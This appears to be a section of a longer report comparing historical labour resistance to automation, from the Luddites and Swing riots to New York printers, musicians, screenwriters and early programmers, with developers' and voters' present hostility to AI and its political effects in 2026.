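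## Machine breaking in England and what it won

A software maintainer who objects to AI can close a pull request, but English textile workers in the 1810s had much less control over the machines in their trades. They asked Parliament for protection, and when it refused, some of them broke the machines. They called themselves Luddites after an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd, and the name is now used for anyone who dislikes a new technology. Theirs is the best-known case of craft resistance, but it did not save their trades. The farm labourers who broke threshing machines in 1830 had more success against the machines. They may also have helped bring about a reform of Parliament, though they gained nothing from it.

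### Who the Luddites were

Luddism was at least three movements. The first began in the East Midlands in 1811 among framework knitters, who made stockings on hand-operated machines called stocking frames. The frame was more than 200 years old, and the knitters made their living from it. They objected to how some hosiers, the merchants who gave out the work, were using it. These hosiers cut pay rates, hired people who had not served an apprenticeship, and sold "cut-ups", cheap stockings that were sewn from pieces of wide cloth and soon came apart. Bands of men broke these hosiers' frames at night and often left other frames in the same village alone.

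| Group | Where | What they attacked | Main grievance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework knitters | Nottinghamshire, Leicestershire, Derbyshire | Stocking frames, old and new | Low pay, shoddy goods, untrained workers |
| Croppers | West Riding of Yorkshire | Gig mills and shearing frames | Machines that did their work |
| Weavers and others | Lancashire and Cheshire | Steam-powered looms and the mills that housed them | Falling pay, dear food |

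Croppers finished woollen cloth by raising its surface and trimming it with heavy hand shears. A gig mill did the raising and a shearing frame did the trimming, so machines could replace the croppers. In April 1812 a large group of them attacked Rawfolds Mill, where the owner, William Cartwright, was waiting with armed guards. Two attackers died. Later that month, Luddites shot dead another mill owner, William Horsfall.

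The last big attack came in 1816, when men destroyed more than 50 lace machines at John Heathcoat's factory in Loughborough. Heathcoat moved his business to Devon.

### The protection they had asked for

The law at first favoured the woollen workers. A statute from the early 1550s banned gig mills, and one from 1563 required a seven-year apprenticeship in many trades. By 1800 most employers ignored these laws, but Parliament had never repealed them. The workers hired lawyers to enforce them, while the employers asked Parliament to repeal them, arguing among other things that the modern gig mill was a different machine from the one the Tudors had banned. Parliament suspended the old woollen laws from 1803 and repealed them in 1809, about three years before the croppers turned to violence.

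The framework knitters wanted a new law. In 1812, with soldiers already stationed around Nottingham, a committee led by the knitter Gravener Henson collected thousands of signatures and took a bill to London. The bill aimed to stop fraudulent goods such as cut-ups, make hosiers display their rates of pay, and ban payment in goods instead of money. The House of Commons passed a weakened version in July, but the House of Lords rejected it.

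The workers had few lawful options. The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 had made trade unions illegal, so a knitter who organised a strike over cut-ups risked prison. In 1813 and 1814 Parliament also repealed what remained of the 1563 rules on wages and apprenticeship.

### Troops, trials and results

Hobsbawm (1952) points out in *The machine breakers* that the government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, many more than Wellington took to Portugal in 1808 to fight Napoleon's army. Frame breakers could be transported to Australia for up to 14 years until March 1812, when Parliament made frame breaking punishable by death. The poet Lord Byron spoke against the bill in the House of Lords.

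Courts in Lancashire and Cheshire hanged ten people that June, some of them for food riots. In January 1813 the authorities in York hanged 17 more. Three had murdered Horsfall, and the others had attacked Rawfolds Mill or raided houses for weapons and money.

Many hosiers in the Midlands raised pay for a time, but the croppers got almost nothing. In a petition to Parliament in 1817, they reported that gig mills in Yorkshire had increased from 5 to 72 since 1806, and machine-driven shears from 100 to 1,462. Of 3,378 croppers, 1,170 had no work and another 1,445 had only some. The petitioners had a reason to exaggerate, but the trade did disappear soon afterwards.

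### Bargaining or hostility to progress?

For more than a century, most historians treated machine breaking as a futile revolt against progress. They saw mechanisation as inevitable and thought that desperate workers who did not understand this had attacked whatever was in front of them. Hobsbawm quotes an otherwise excellent book from 1950 that still called Luddism "pointless" and "frenzied".

Hobsbawm answered that much of the wrecking was "collective bargaining by riot". A strike works only if nobody does the work, which was hard to ensure when knitters were scattered across hundreds of cottages, had no strike fund and were poor enough to take each other's jobs. Breaking the frames stopped production even if other knitters were willing to work. It also cost the employer money, because most firms owned the frames and rented them to the knitters. In 1814 the town clerk of Nottingham described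 a strike against one firm, J. and George Ray, whose workers mostly owned their frames and so could hurt the firm by stopping work. He thought breaking frames was perhaps the workers' most effective method against the other firms.

Workers had sometimes won concessions by destroying their employers' property. In the 1720s, weavers in the west of England broke into their employers' houses, cut up cloth and got something like a collective contract. Miners in Northumberland burned pit machinery in the 1740s and won a large pay rise. In 1765 they smashed machines again and won the right to choose their employer when their yearly contracts ended.

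Hobsbawm accepts that other workers attacked machines to protect their jobs, but he thinks they chose their targets with some care. In 1778–80, Lancashire rioters spared spinning machines with up to 24 spindles and destroyed the larger ones, which were suitable only for factories. The silk weavers of Spitalfields in London were protecting their living when they rioted against labour-saving machines in 1675, against people wearing printed calico in 1719, and against immigrants working for less in 1736.

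In *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), Thompson wanted to rescue the "Luddite cropper" and other losers of the period from "the enormous condescension of posterity". He grants that their hostility to industry may have been backward-looking, but insists that their hopes made sense given what they had lived through. In his account, Luddism was working people's response to Parliament stripping them of old protections against their will, and in the north it came close to a political revolution.

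Hobsbawm and Thompson are often cited together, but Thompson disliked histories that search the past for forerunners, such as early examples of "rational industrial relations". Hobsbawm's account, which gives the frame breakers sound tactical reasons, is open to that criticism. Other writers have put more weight on what the workers valued. According to Saylor Academy's *Machine-Breaking in England and France*, the historian George Rudé adopted Hobsbawm's phrase but considered the survival of traditional values the key to such protests. The introduction to Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Une armée de justiciers*, a French translation of Thompson's chapter on the Luddites, says that they fought for workers' autonomy and pride in good work. Some of today's engineers mourn their craft in a similar way.

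Hobsbawm's reading fits the Midlands best. The knitters there broke machines of an old type, targeted particular employers, and campaigned at the same time for a bill on pay and quality. His reading fits Yorkshire less well, because the croppers did want the gig mills and shearing frames gone. But they had gone to court and to Parliament first, which is hard to reconcile with a blind frenzy. Thompson's revolutionary underground is the least certain part, since much of the evidence comes from government spies, who had good reason to exaggerate. The older view is right that the croppers lost, but it describes their aims poorly.

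The machine breakers also had more support than the older view suggests, although it did not produce a law. According to Hobsbawm, nobody in Nottinghamshire denounced a single Luddite, although plenty of small employers must have known who they were. Manufacturers in Rossendale, in Lancashire, passed resolutions against power looms some years before workers there smashed any. A small master with a few looms had as much to fear from a steam-powered mill as the weavers did.

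### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

The Swing riots began in Kent in August 1830 and took their name from "Captain Swing", the invented signature on many of the rioters' threatening letters. Over the next two years, farm labourers and village craftsmen were responsible for more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties, including arson, looting and attacks on officials. They attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone.

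Threshing separates grain from its husks. Labourers had always done it by hand with a wooden flail, and it provided up to half of their winter income. It was hard work but not a skilled craft, so the Swing riots are only a loose parallel to the croppers' campaign. A horse-driven threshing machine let each worker thresh about five times as much, and a water-driven one about ten times. The labourers had other troubles, including a bad harvest and the enclosure of common land where they had once kept animals.

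Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tried to estimate how much threshing machines contributed to the riots. They searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to 1830 for advertisements mentioning the machines, usually because a farm with one was for sale, and added machines listed in government-backed farming surveys. Across 9,674 parishes, riots broke out in 13.6 per cent of those without a recorded machine and 26.1 per cent of those with one. After accounting for population, occupations and distance from the first riot, each recorded machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 more riots; the average parish had 0.31.

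This comparison could mislead, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers preferred to grow on light soils, so parishes on heavy clay had fewer machines for reasons unrelated to the labourers' mood. Before 1830, unrest had been no less common in heavy-soil parishes than elsewhere. A parish entirely on heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than one with no heavy soil, a ratio of about 6.4 riots per machine.

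That is an implausible number of riots for one machine, and the figure is probably inflated because most machines never appeared in the newspapers. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but Caprettini and Voth found advertisements for machines in only 36 of those. If advertisements covered roughly one machine in nine everywhere, each machine would have added about 0.7 riots, which is still a large effect.

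The machines caused less unrest where labourers could look for work elsewhere. In the half of parishes nearest to a manufacturing town, the link between machines and riots was about a third as strong as in the other half. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land. Caprettini and Voth treat both results as suggestive, because they could not use the soil method on these smaller groups of parishes.

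The courts sentenced 252 people to death for their part in the riots. The authorities hanged 19 of them and transported nearly 500 people to Australia. Even so, the labourers had some success against the machines. An official quoted by Hobsbawm said that farmers around Hindon in Wiltshire put out the machines the mob had not reached so that they could be destroyed. So many magistrates advised farmers to stop using the machines that the home secretary, Lord Melbourne, had to remind them that the law protected machines like any other property.

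An earlier working paper, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, found that patenting and the adoption of new technology slowed for decades in the areas that had riots. Caprettini and Voth left this finding out of the published article, so it is weaker evidence than their main result.

### Did the riots help to pass the Great Reform Act?

While the labourers were rioting, the country was arguing over who should elect Parliament. At most 3 per cent of the English population could vote. Manchester, Leeds and Birmingham had no members of Parliament (MPs), while Dunwich, a port that had mostly fallen into the sea, had two. In November 1830 the Whigs, who favoured a limited reform, replaced the Tories, who opposed it. Their reform bill passed its first important vote in March 1831 by 302 to 301. The prime minister, Earl Grey, then secured a spring election that became in effect a referendum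 on the bill.

Most of the riots took place between the elections of 1830 and 1831. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, used this timing to test whether nearby violence made voters more favourable to reform. They mapped 2,818 riots, counted those within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies, and compared the counts with the share of seats the Whigs and their Radical allies won. That share rose from 42.9 per cent in 1830 to 56.6 per cent in 1831.

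| Method | Estimated effect on the reformers' share of seats |
|---|---|
| Comparing constituencies, with allowance for earlier results and local conditions | 0.47 percentage points for each nearby riot |
| Matching constituencies that had more than one riot with similar ones that did not | About 14 points |
| Using distance from the first riots | 2.53 points for each nearby riot |

The last method relies on how the riots spread. They began at Sevenoaks in Kent and moved along the roads, so a constituency many days' walk away tended to have fewer riots, whatever its politics. As a check, Aidt and Franck ran the same tests on the 1830 election, which came before nearly all the riots, and found no effect.

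Aidt and Franck say that their smallest estimate accounts for about half of the reformers' gain. That looks too high, because the average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, and at 0.47 points per riot these would account for about 4.5 points, a third of the 13.7-point rise. The estimates from the other two methods could account for most or all of it. In their interpretation, voters who saw the violence feared a revolution and hoped that a limited reform would prevent one. They conclude that reform would have come without the riots, but not in 1832.

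Saiegh (2024) rejects that conclusion in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*. One problem is that constituencies in the same county are all about the same distance from Sevenoaks, so they provide less evidence than 244 independent cases would. When Saiegh allows for this in the simplest version of the distance method, in the online appendix, the estimate becomes so uncertain that the true effect could be zero.

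Saiegh also estimates, by several methods, that the riots gained the reformers between 23 and 30 seats. Losing 26 seats to the other side would have reduced the government's majority by 52 votes, and its average majority during the detailed debates of 1831 was 91. It would have lost six more of the 36 divisions, but none of the six was vital to the bill. A broader measure, which counts riots up to 50 kilometres away, gives a gain of 46 seats. Losing those would have reduced the majority by 92, just under the average of 96.5 that Saiegh uses for that comparison.

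The bill would probably have passed the Commons anyway, although the vote would have been close on the broadest measure. But the House of Lords also had to give way, and it might have held out longer against a government with a small majority.

The one-vote victory in March 1831 is a better test of what influenced the politicians themselves. Aidt and Franck, in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, compared how MPs voted with events in the places they represented. Rural riots made no difference. Violence in towns had some influence, but petitions and peaceful public meetings had more, and some MPs also voted for reform because they or their areas stood to gain. This need not contradict the election study, because voters lived near the rural riots, while most MPs did not live in the constituencies they represented.

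Cox, Fresh and Saiegh (2023), in *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform*, argue that the Act's voting rules were part of a wider effort to limit the power of the executive. Fear of revolution may therefore not have been the main reason for the Act. Together, these studies make it likely that the riots won the reformers some seats, but not that they decided the outcome.

### Who got what from reform

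The Great Reform Act became law in June 1832. It took seats from places like Dunwich, gave them to the industrial cities and the counties, and raised the electorate from 2–3 per cent of the English population to 4–6 per cent. The new voters were mostly owners or tenants of fairly valuable property. The farm labourers were not among them. They had rioted for higher wages, winter work and an end to the threshing machines, and there is little sign that most of them had also rioted for the vote.

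A revolt can therefore fail to save a trade and still lead other people to support a wider reform, though they will do so for their own reasons. The voters in Aidt and Franck's account wanted protection from the rioters, and they backed a bill from Whig leaders who had favoured limited reform long before the Swing riots. The same Whig government sent troops against the rioters and set up special courts to try them. If hostility among developers helps to pass a law on AI, that law may also be one that others had already drafted.

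Some of what the reformed Parliament did next hurt the labourers. Under the Poor Law, parishes had topped up low wages and supported men without winter work. In 1834 Parliament rewrote the law so that those who needed help could be sent to a workhouse instead. Most farm labourers could not vote until 1884.

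## Printers, musicians, screenwriters and earlier programmers

Unlike the Luddites, New York's newspaper printers, America's musicians and Hollywood's screenwriters could legally strike, and each group stopped work to seek terms for the use of a technology that threatened its jobs. Programmers have faced automation of their own work since the 1950s. They had hardly any unions, yet there are far more programmers now than there were then. These cases can be compared with that of today's developers by looking at what the technology took over, what leverage the workers had, what they won, and whether anyone outside the trade gained.

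### New York's printers

In 1962 printers still set New York's newspapers on Linotype machines. An operator typed at a keyboard, and the machine cast each line of text from molten metal. Publishers wanted to run the machines from punched paper tape, and news agencies could supply ready-made tape for stock-market tables. Publishers were also interested in "cold type", in which a computer arranges the text and a photographic process reproduces it.

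The printers belonged to Local 6 of the International Typographical Union, or "Big Six". *Working-Class New York* (Freeman, 2021) describes their unusual control over the composing rooms, where they set the type. Even the foremen were union members, and the publishers did not dare to automate without the union's agreement. The union's president, Bertram Powers, described its tradition as "craft pride and identity as union men" in an interview quoted by Labor Arts. Its members also had the right to reset advertisements and tables that arrived as finished type. According to TIME's *Labor* (1963), nobody used the copies, which printers called "bogus" or "dead horse". Resetting the type cost the publishers an estimated $1.2 million a year, according to Vanity Fair's *The Long Goodbye* (2012).

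On 8 December 1962 Powers called a strike at the four newspapers he thought could best afford one. The other publishers locked out their staff within hours. The strike lasted 114 days, partly because printers across the country voted by almost three to one to give 3 per cent of their earnings to the strike fund.

The strike made little sense as a pay dispute. The publishers had offered a raise of $9.20 a week before it began, and the printers settled for $12.63. At their old pay of about $145 a week, the extra $3.43 would have taken some 13 years to make up for the lost wages, ignoring strike benefits. The terms on automation mattered more. The publishers could use typesetting tape only within strict limits. They could not lay anyone off because of it, and they had to share the savings with the union. Having to share the savings could keep a publisher from using a machine at all. TIME's *Unions*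 reports that the *New York Post* gave up a typesetting computer after Big Six asked for half the savings in wages.

People outside the printing trade mostly lost from the dispute. It put about 20,000 newspaper employees out of work, only 3,000 of them printers. Hotels and restaurants dismissed 5,000 workers, and 350 blind, disabled or elderly news sellers went out of business. The city's building commissioner complained that slum landlords feared a fine much less without a story about it in the *Times*. Four of the city's seven main dailies had closed by 1967. The writer Tom Wolfe, who worked for one of them, blamed the union, though several papers were already weak and television was taking their advertising.

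The Newspaper Guild, which represented journalists and office staff, struck the *Times* in 1965 for a veto of its own and failed to get it. The Guild feared that any jobs on the new machines would go to the printers. TIME's *Newspapers* quotes one of its leaders saying that its members did not want to be "treated like second-class citizens".

### Jobs for life

By the 1970s the printers could no longer stop newspapers from publishing. In September 1973 Powers went to a trade show disguised as an apprentice to look at the new typesetting equipment. He asked a salesman whether it was worthwhile, and the salesman said it was good enough to make union printers irrelevant. In May 1974 the *Daily News* published without its printers.

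The *News* and the *Times* still needed the union's consent to automate permanently. They got it through an eleven-year agreement that guaranteed jobs for life to 1,785 printers and regular substitutes. History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation* dates the agreement to 29 July 1974. It let the papers automate as much as they liked, drop the old work rules and shrink the workforce as people left. The papers also gave each printer six months' paid leave and offered $2,500 to anyone who retired. Union members approved the deal by 1,009 votes to 41, according to TIME's *The Press*.

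The *Times* printed its last Linotype edition in July 1978. The guarantee held, and one printer it covered was still on the paper's payroll in 2012. But young people could no longer enter the trade, and within a few years the composing rooms were what Freeman called "ghost towns". The union survived only by merging with a larger one. Automation also weakened the other newspaper unions that had supported the printers in 1962, because managers could now publish a paper even when most of the staff were on strike.

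The dockers' leader Harry Bridges had struck a similar bargain on the American west coast in 1960, accepting machinery in return for payments into a fund for displaced workers. He told TIME that the deal "doesn't really help any of the new people coming in", and he called the rest "a social problem" that collective bargaining could not solve.

### Musicians against recorded music

Recording was an unusual threat to musicians because they made the product that replaced them. James Petrillo, president of the American Federation of Musicians from 1940, liked to point out that the iceman had not built the refrigerator. In the late 1920s, cinemas that switched to sound films dismissed their orchestras. The union bought newspaper advertisements against "canned music", but audiences preferred the new films. Radio stations and bars then began playing records where they might have hired a band.

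Developers who object to AI training can make a similar complaint, since models learned to program from code that developers had written. But record companies needed a new performance for every new record, so the musicians could pressure them by refusing to record, while open source authors cannot withhold code that a company has already copied.

From 1 August 1942, Petrillo forbade union members to record for any commercial company. The companies had expected the ban and spent July recording as much as they could. They also reissued old recordings, including a Frank Sinatra record that had sold about 5,000 copies when first released and now became a hit. Singers did not belong to the union, so the companies kept recording them, with vocal groups in place of orchestras.

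Decca settled in September 1943, after 13 months. RCA Victor and Columbia held out until November 1944. By then the union had defied the National War Labor Board and a personal appeal from President Roosevelt. The companies agreed to pay a small royalty on each record into a union fund, which paid musicians to play free public concerts. In 1947 Congress banned employers from paying into union-controlled funds. After a second recording ban in 1948, an independent trustee ran a new fund with the same purpose, which still pays for free concerts.

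The musicians' fund is the clearest example of a benefit to people outside a trade. Audiences in parks, schools and hospitals heard free live music, and musicians who had never made a record could earn something from the industry that had taken their work. The fund did nothing to slow recording, and Americans' record purchases rose from 127 million in 1941 to 400 million in 1947. The ban may have hurt the big bands by giving singers two years without competition from them, although the bands had already lost many players and the petrol for their tours because of the war.

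The fund later divided the union. Studio musicians in Los Angeles resented that money from their recordings went to players elsewhere, and some of them formed a rival union in 1958. Open source developers might have a similar dispute over a levy on AI companies, because someone would have to decide whether the money went to the people whose code had trained the models, to overworked maintainers, or to programmers who had lost their jobs.

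### The screenwriters' strike of 2023

When the Writers Guild of America went on strike in May 2023, AI had replaced few if any of its members, but the union was worried about what studios might do next. Screenwriters earn much less for revising a script than for writing one, so a studio could have AI produce a poor first draft and hire a writer to fix it at the lower rate. *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023) quotes Mike Schur, a member of the union's bargaining committee, who feared that the studios might decide "we don't need you" before the next negotiations in 2026.

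The writers had leverage because a single contract covered the major studios. When they stopped work, much of American film and television eventually stopped too, and the actors joined them on strike in July. The writers returned after almost five months, and 99 per cent of those who voted approved the new contract, according to Michigan Public (2023).

The 2023 Hollywood writers' agreement defines a writer as a person, so it does not count a machine's text as literary material. The full clause, reproduced in *What the 2023 Hollywood Writers’ Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023), governs pay and credit rather than banning AI text, although the union's summary says that AI "can't write or rewrite literary material". If a studio gives a writer an unpublished AI screenplay to rewrite, it must pay at least the minimum for a whole new screenplay, plus the supplement for starting with no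 assigned material, so it saves nothing on that writer's minimum pay by starting with a machine's draft. The AI text also cannot reduce the writer's credit. If the studio then hires a second writer to revise the first writer's version, the second writer gets the ordinary rewrite rate.

| Subject | What the 2023 contract says |
|---|---|
| Compulsory use | A studio cannot require a writer to write with AI |
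| Voluntary use | A writer may use AI if the studio agrees |
| Disclosure | A studio must tell a writer when material it supplies came from AI |
| Training on scripts | Unresolved, with both sides keeping their legal rights |
| Future plans | Each studio must meet the union at least twice a year, on request, to discuss its use of AI |

Many developers would welcome the first of these terms. The engineer at the Danish company who felt pushed to work through agents could have cited such a clause and declined. It would not have protected the engineer's job if colleagues who used agents got more done, and the screenwriters' clause has the same weakness.

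### What changed in 2026

The writers negotiated again in 2026, after three years of rapid progress in AI, and their AI terms barely changed. The one addition listed in WGA (2026) is that a studio must notify the union if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system, and the union can then ask for a meeting to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers. The contract itself, WGA's *2026 MBA MOA* (2026), is narrower than this summary suggests, covering only paid licences to companies outside the studio's own group, for systems that the public can use. The clause does not guarantee writers any payment, and it would not require a studio to tell the union if it trained a private model on its own scripts.

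According to TheWrap's *The WGA-AMPTP Deal Reflects a Major Shift in Hollywood’s Labor Talks*, the Writers Guild of America thought its 2023 protections still largely worked. Its one big concern about AI was the licensing of scripts for training. Talks on licensing soon stalled, partly because a $1 billion deal between Disney and OpenAI had collapsed. The studios cited the collapse as a sign that they had no serious way yet to earn money from such licences.

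A key aim of the negotiations was to rescue the union's health fund, which was short of money after film and television work shrank. Union-covered television writing jobs had fallen by 1,319 in a year. The studios agreed to put about $280 million of new money into the fund over four years, and the writers accepted a four-year contract instead of the usual three-year one.

Members approved the contract with 90 per cent of the vote, according to Associated Press' *Screenwriters overwhelmingly approve a 4-year contract with Hollywood studios* (2026). The entertainment newsletter The Ankler criticised the deal in a commentary titled *The WGA Had Three Years to Think About AI. They Didn’t*. That is a little harsh, since losing health insurance is a more urgent problem for a writer than a training licence nobody has signed. But the next negotiations are not until 2030, and the writers may have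 less leverage by then.

Some people outside the trade did benefit. The 2023 terms gave other unions a model, and in June 2026 actors ratified a contract with protections against AI-generated performers, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026) reports. The screenwriters' eastern branch, WGA East, has also lobbied for wider laws. Its *Artificial Intelligence* lists support for bills on disclosing training data, labelling AI-made content and preventing discrimination by algorithms. The anti-discrimination bill would help people in any job. None of the listed bills is aimed at catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

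### "Automatic programming"

The historian Nathan Ensmenger shows in *The Computer Boys Take Over* (2010) that managers have hoped to do without skilled programmers for almost as long as the job has existed. In the late 1940s the designers of early computers expected a scientist to plan a calculation and a "coder", often a woman, to translate the plan into machine instructions, which they considered clerical work. But coding turned out to require many difficult decisions, and finding the mistakes could take longer than writing the code.

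In the 1950s, "automatic programming" meant having the computer do this translation. A programmer wrote something close to algebra or English, and a program called a compiler turned it into machine instructions. An IBM team led by John Backus began work on Fortran, a language for scientific calculation, and predicted in 1954 that it would "virtually eliminate coding and debugging".

Many programmers were sceptical of compilers, saying that compiled programs would run more slowly than hand-written ones. Early compilers did produce slower programs, which mattered when computer time was very expensive. Backus thought that pride was also a reason for the scepticism. He later wrote that some programmers of the time saw themselves as "a priesthood guarding skills and mysteries far too complex for ordinary mortals".

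The resistance did not last long. IBM released Fortran in 1957, and programs compiled with it often ran nearly as fast as good hand-written ones. In a 1958 survey of 26 sites that had the computer Fortran was designed for, more than half were using the language for most of their problems. Programmers who had doubted the compiler adopted it because it spared them tedious work, and no union had to agree to the change.

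Managers kept trying to simplify programming. The designers of Cobol, a business language from around 1960, made it resemble English partly so that managers could read it. In *Programmers and Managers* (1977), the sociologist Philip Kraft argued that employers were making programming more like assembly-line work, as factories had done with other crafts. They separated design from coding, bought ready-made programs, and imposed "structured programming", rules that limit how the parts of a program can connect. The rules made code easier to understand, but Kraft thought they also made programmers easier to supervise and replace.

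Programmers hardly organised against any of this. Professional societies did try to control who entered the trade, and in 1962 one introduced an examination for a certificate in data processing, but employers were short of staff and hired people without the certificate.

### Why the trade survived

Kraft described real changes, and many programmers ended up with narrow, repetitive work. But the trade kept growing. In 1967, *Fortune* magazine published an article titled "Help Wanted: 50,000 Programmers". By 2024, the United States had about 1.7 million software developers.

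Easier programming was part of the reason. As computers and code became cheaper, companies found uses for software that would once have cost too much. Scientists and engineers could write their own programs without learning the machine's instructions. People outside the trade therefore gained a great deal from the automation, but not from the resistance to it.

The other reason is that compilers automated only part of the job. Ensmenger stresses that a payroll system has to fit the organisation that uses it, including its exceptions and the habits of its staff. Somebody had to learn these details, settle disagreements about them and specify the result exactly. The program then needed changes for as long as anyone used it, and this maintenance often cost more than writing it. Programmers owed their pay and independence to doing this work when few others could.

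### How coding agents differ

A compiler needs complete instructions, so the programmer of the imaginary calendar program has to notice that some days have 25 hours and write a rule for them. With a coding agent, a user can report that appointments are off by an hour, and the agent may find the cause, choose a rule, write it and test it. The agent is then doing some of the work that protected programmers from earlier automation. Agents also do maintenance, as curl's maintainers found when they began receiving AI reports of real flaws faster than they could fix them.

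Programmers rarely need to read a compiler's output, because compilers follow fixed rules and seldom make mistakes. An AI coding agent can misunderstand the task, so someone who knows the code still has to check its work. This keeps skilled people employed for now, but their jobs are protected only as long as agents make such mistakes, which developers of AI models are working hard to eliminate.

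The pace of change is also different. Programmers had years to move from machine instructions to Fortran, and could then use it for a whole career. By METR's measure, the best AI models' time horizons grew more than tenfold in about a year.

Demand for software could still grow fast enough to keep most developers employed, as it did before. The failed predictions of the 1950s are a good reason to distrust anyone who gives a date for the end of programming as a job. They are weaker evidence that the job will never end, because programmers stayed employed by doing the part of the work that no machine could do, and that part is shrinking.

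### What developers have to bargain with

| Group | What the machine took over | Leverage | What they won | Who else gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites, 1811–16 | Cloth finishing and weaving (the knitters' frames were old) | Sabotage and local support | Higher pay for some knitters, for a time | Hardly anyone |
| New York printers, 1962–74 | Typesetting | Control of composing rooms | Limits on tape, then 1,785 jobs for life | Hardly anyone |
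| Musicians, 1942–48 | Live performance | A union of most instrumentalists | A royalty on records | Audiences at free concerts |
| Screenwriters, 2023–26 | First drafts, potentially | One contract covering the major studios | Rules on pay, credit and compulsory use | Other unions, as a model |
| Programmers, 1950s–70s | Translation into machine code | Scarce skill | Good pay, through demand and not bargaining | Anyone who used software |
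| Developers today | Writing, testing and fixing code | Open source projects and scarce knowledge | Project rules on AI | Users, where the rules keep out bad code |

The unions' main gains were for their own members. They got little for future workers, and nothing in their agreements resembles a safety law for the general public. This suggests that developers who organise over AI would ask for terms such as consent before their work is used to train AI, a right to refuse the tools, or severance pay.

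Developers also have less bargaining power than the unions had. Few of them belong to a union, and no organization controls who may work as a programmer, so an employer facing a strike could hire replacements or send the work abroad. A strike would also do less immediate damage, because software can keep running without its developers until something breaks, while a newspaper in 1962 could not publish the next day without its printers.

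Software developers' control of open source projects gives them leverage, because AI companies build their products on the same free software as everyone else. The leverage is limited because a company that disliked a project's rules could copy the code and continue with its own version. But it would lose the maintainers' help, which for a complicated project may be worth more than the code.

Some developers still have scarce knowledge. Someone who has looked after a bank's payment system for 15 years may be the only person who knows why a strange line of code is there. An AI agent cannot learn the reason from the code if nobody wrote it down. Developers with such knowledge can bargain for themselves, as programmers did in the 1960s, but recent graduates don't have it.

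Most developers use AI, but they can still resist it. The framework knitters earned their living on the stocking frame, and the screenwriters made sure that they could use AI with a studio's consent. These workers were fighting over who would control a machine and who would benefit from it, and a developer who uses an AI agent every day can fight over the same things.

Still, developers' daily use of coding agents weakens any threat to stop using them. Petrillo's musicians gave up recording income for up to 27 months, and nothing suggests that many developers would give up agents for that long to win a contract, let alone a law. Many like the tools, and those who don't may worry that colleagues who keep using agents will do their share of the work. As agents become able to write and maintain more code alone, employers come closer to the position of the *Daily News* in 1974, when it could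 publish without its printers.

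## Whether hostility to AI becomes AI risk law

Developers have little bargaining power over AI, so their hostility may matter most as a small part of a wider public backlash. In November 2026 voters restricted data centres in towns across ten states, and anger about data centres contributed to a heavy Republican defeat. Three states have also passed laws on severe AI risks. But two of those laws came before most of the anger, and there is little evidence so far that hostility to AI produced any of them.

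### What voters object to

More Americans view AI negatively than positively, by 46 per cent to 26 per cent in an NBC survey from early 2026 cited by Understanding AI.

Opposition to data centres has grown quickly. In September 2025, 44 per cent of Americans said they would welcome one nearby, according to Fortune (2025). PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* reports that opposition in Annenberg's polls rose from 49 per cent early in 2026 to 61 per cent that summer. In a Gallup survey in May, seven in ten opposed an AI data centre in their own community. The pollsters asked different questions, so only the Annenberg figures are good evidence of a trend.

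How much the issue appears to matter to voters depends on the question asked. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an October NBC poll in which 3 per cent called AI data centres the country's most important issue. According to Gage, 56 per cent of voters in NBC's exit poll a month later said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. This is probably not independent confirmation, because the networks usually share exit-poll interviews.

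Both results can be true, since a voter can name several major factors but only one most important issue. Someone who blames a data centre for a higher electricity bill might tell one pollster that the cost of living is their most important issue and another that data centres were a major factor. Reason makes the same point.

Opponents of data centres mostly name local harms, such as noise, falling property values, and energy and water use. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists energy bills, land use and local control. At a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, in September 2025, more than a hundred people spoke against a data centre reportedly meant for Meta, and almost two-thirds of the speakers mentioned water. Understanding AI considers the water complaint greatly exaggerated but takes the electricity complaint more seriously.

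None of these complaints is about catastrophic misuse or loss of control. The exit polls can't show how voters rank those risks, because the headline question combined AI with data centres. David Shor, a Democratic data analyst, says AI is a rare issue on which voters of both parties want regulation. He may well be right, but the regulation they want could be an electricity tariff or a safety test.

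### Who spent the money

The Higher Ground Institute, which Gage runs, reports that AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million by 6 November, based on Transformer's tracker of official filings. The industry camp, which Gage calls the Tech Right, spent $27.9 million, and safety and populist groups together spent $44.4 million. The institute takes part in the debate it describes, so its election figures need checking.

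A separate tracker, run by the writer Molly White, counted a similar total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The two totals differ by nearly $7 million, perhaps because the trackers include different groups and payments. For example, the industry's spending for Senator Darline Graham in South Carolina was $3.2 million in the filings Gage used and $4.8 million in press reports.

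Much larger figures count donations, not all of which were spent on races. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies and their leading executives and investors gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated groups. Leading the Future, the main industry network, finished the campaign with more than $20 million unspent. The Center also counts Anthropic's donations as industry money, while Transformer's tracker counts spending by the network Anthropic funds as "pro-safety".

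The safety side's lead in spending is a poor measure of the backlash's strength, because most of its money came through Public First, the Anthropic-backed network that includes Jobs and Democracy PAC. The populist group Tomorrow Together, whose leaders include a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, spent $6.5 million, according to ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026).

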